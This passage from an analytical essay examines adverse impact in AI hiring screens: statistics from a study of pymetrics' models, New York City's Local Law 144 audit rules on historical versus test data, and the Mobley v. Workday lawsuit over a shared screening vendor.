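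The 10.62% is a share of the 772 positions tested, those where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, not of all 1,746. Even 30 applicants can be too few for the test to detect a large difference. If a screen recommends 12 of 15 white applicants and 8 of 15 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.67 but *z* is only about 1.5, so the position passes.

About 60% of applicants have no recorded race, and the researchers did not try to infer it. They expect their results to understate the total amount of adverse impact, because some affected people are not counted and some positions had too few applicants of known race to test. That is reasonable for the totals, but the percentage could be too high or too low. Employers decided whether pymetrics could collect demographic data, so some employers may be missing altogether, and their positions may have had more or less adverse impact than the rest.

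### What separate screens would show

Of the 139 findings of adverse impact in the table, 82 were against Black applicants and four were against white applicants. If the findings had been spread across the four groups in proportion to the number of positions tested for each, about 33 would have been against Black applicants and 37 against white applicants. Group size does not explain the difference, because there were only slightly fewer Hispanic applicants than Black applicants, yet just six findings were against Hispanic applicants.

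Pymetrics' models tended to disadvantage the same groups, but separate screening by each employer might have done so too. Employers that share no vendor may still share a prejudice, or reward qualifications that some groups have had less chance to acquire. As with individuals, the cause of agreement between decisions cannot be inferred from the agreement alone, and Bommasani and colleagues do not calculate a baseline of independent decisions for groups.

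The share of positions with adverse impact would be a poor guide to the effect of sharing anyway. Suppose ten employers use separate, independent screens, each with a 10% chance of adverse impact against Black applicants. On average one position is affected, and there is a 35% chance that none is. If all ten employers use one model and their applicants are similar, the average is still one, but there is a 90% chance that no position is affected and a 10% chance that all ten are. Sharing changes how adverse impact clusters, and one vendor's records cannot show how it would cluster across several vendors. A shared vendor might also reduce the average, if it corrects its models for group differences and the alternatives do not.

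The researchers also do not report how many employers or distinct models the 82 positions involved, so it is unclear how widely the positions were spread. Few people encountered adverse impact repeatedly. The 82 positions received 39,986 applications from 36,921 Black applicants, so at most 3,065 of these people, or 8%, applied to more than one.

Gaps too small to violate the four-fifths rule can still matter for people who apply repeatedly. At the pooled rates, the models rejected 47.5% of Black applicants and 41.7% of white applicants. If four decisions were independent, 5.1% of Black applicants and 3.0% of white applicants would be rejected all four times, making the risk about 1.7 times as high for Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues do not report systemic rejection rates by race, which would show the actual difference.

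For comparison, they cite Kline, Rose and Walters's experiment with invented applications as showing that 7% of positions discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names. The 7% and the 10.62% are close but measure different things. The experiment isolated the effect of a name, whereas a gap in selection rates includes every difference between the real people who applied. An employer that ignores names but requires a degree would show no name effect, yet it could show adverse impact if a smaller share of its Black applicants have degrees.

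An employer can also satisfy the four-fifths rule while discriminating. The average name effect in the experiment was 2.1 percentage points, with a contact rate of about 24%, so an employer with an average name effect would have an impact ratio of about 0.92. A like-for-like baseline would need selection rates by race among real applicants to similar jobs at employers that use other vendors or no vendor.

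### Real data and test data in New York's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, involves a similar choice between real and invented applicants. It bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, race and combinations of the two.

Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an audit must normally use historical data, which employers collect when they use the tool on real candidates. Any other data counts as test data, which could include invented applicants and is allowed only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. An employer with three years of sufficient records therefore may not rely on test data, though one about to use a tool for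 the first time may.

The historical data used in an audit may come from several employers. Under the department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), those employers need not have used the tool to hire for the same type of position. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it gave the auditor its own data or has never used the tool. In the department's worked example, a vendor supplies records from multiple employers and the auditor merges them into one table. The selection rate is 44% for Black applicants and 52% for white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.84, but a reader cannot tell whether one employer accounts for the whole gap.

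An audit of pymetrics that followed this model could therefore report a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants without mentioning the 82 positions. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors test each position separately. The rule allows this, because the calculations it requires are only a minimum. The law does not require employers to act on a low ratio, but they remain subject to the laws against discrimination.

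Pooled historical data could also reveal systemic rejection, because a vendor with several clients may hold several outcomes for the same person. But the required tables only count people by group, so one woman rejected four times looks the same as four women rejected once each.

An auditor could use test data to run the same applicants through the tool as each employer has configured it, and count how many fail every time. The department has set no requirements for creating test data beyond asking auditors to explain its source, so an employer could pay for this test but is not required to. The test would also cover only one vendor's tool.

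In practice the audits provide less information than the rules allow. Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, which covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They criticise unclear pooling, questionable uses of test data and missing demographic information, and calculate that the missing information could often hide a breach of the four-fifths rule. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 white applicants and 50 of 100 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.83. If another 50 Black applicants left the question about race blank, and the tool selected 15 of them, the true ratio is 0.72. The city does not let auditors fill such gaps by inferring people's race.

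DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of the city's AI hiring law "ineffective" in December 2025, citing the handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known legal challenge to a shared screening vendor is *Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in San Francisco. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its AI hiring tools and that all of them rejected him. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* that the plaintiffs say some rejections came within hours, which they take as a sign of automated screening. Workday denies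 wrongdoing and says its customers control how they sort and reject applicants.

Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs, but Mobley argues that it is liable as the employers' agent. In July 2024 the court let the claims proceed, as Law and the Workplace reported in *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). The judge rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, leaving disparate impact, the theory that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group.

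In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a nationwide collective action. It found that Mobley had sufficiently alleged a unified policy of using Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). This reasoning lets people rejected by different employers bring their claims together because those employers used the same vendor. But the standard is lenient at this stage, and the court looks more closely once the parties have exchanged evidence (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

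On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify the case as a class action. On 10 November, Workday opposed the request and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027. The court has not yet decided whether Workday's tools disadvantage any group.

Workday disputes that its customers share a single algorithm. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's filings, which describe three challenged features. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits the job, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built the features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored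 the great majority of the 15,000 people.

A hundred rejections of one person are by themselves weak evidence of a shared algorithm. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that Workday's recruiting software handled more than 356 million applications in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 per 100 applications. If every application had that chance of success independently, only about one person in 2,700 would get no offer from 100 applications. But if people's chances followed a beta distribution and differed just enough to give two outcomes for the same person a correlation of 0.05, about 7% of people would get no offer from 100 applications, even without a shared algorithm.

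Evidence from many employers would be more informative, and the court may have ordered some of it. AI CERTs reports that the judge made Workday identify the customers that used modules related to HiredScore, a screening product that Workday had acquired. Such a list would let the parties separate employers that used the challenged features from those that did not.

Workday makes a comparison of this kind in its filings. It states that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The comparison is relevant, but people who sue over rejections will mostly report rejections, so their declarations are unlikely to reveal a difference between the two groups of employers. A better test would take everyone who applied to both kinds of employer for similar jobs, including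 those who got interviews or offers, and compare how often each kind rejected them. The filings do not give the number of applicants the software rejected. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.
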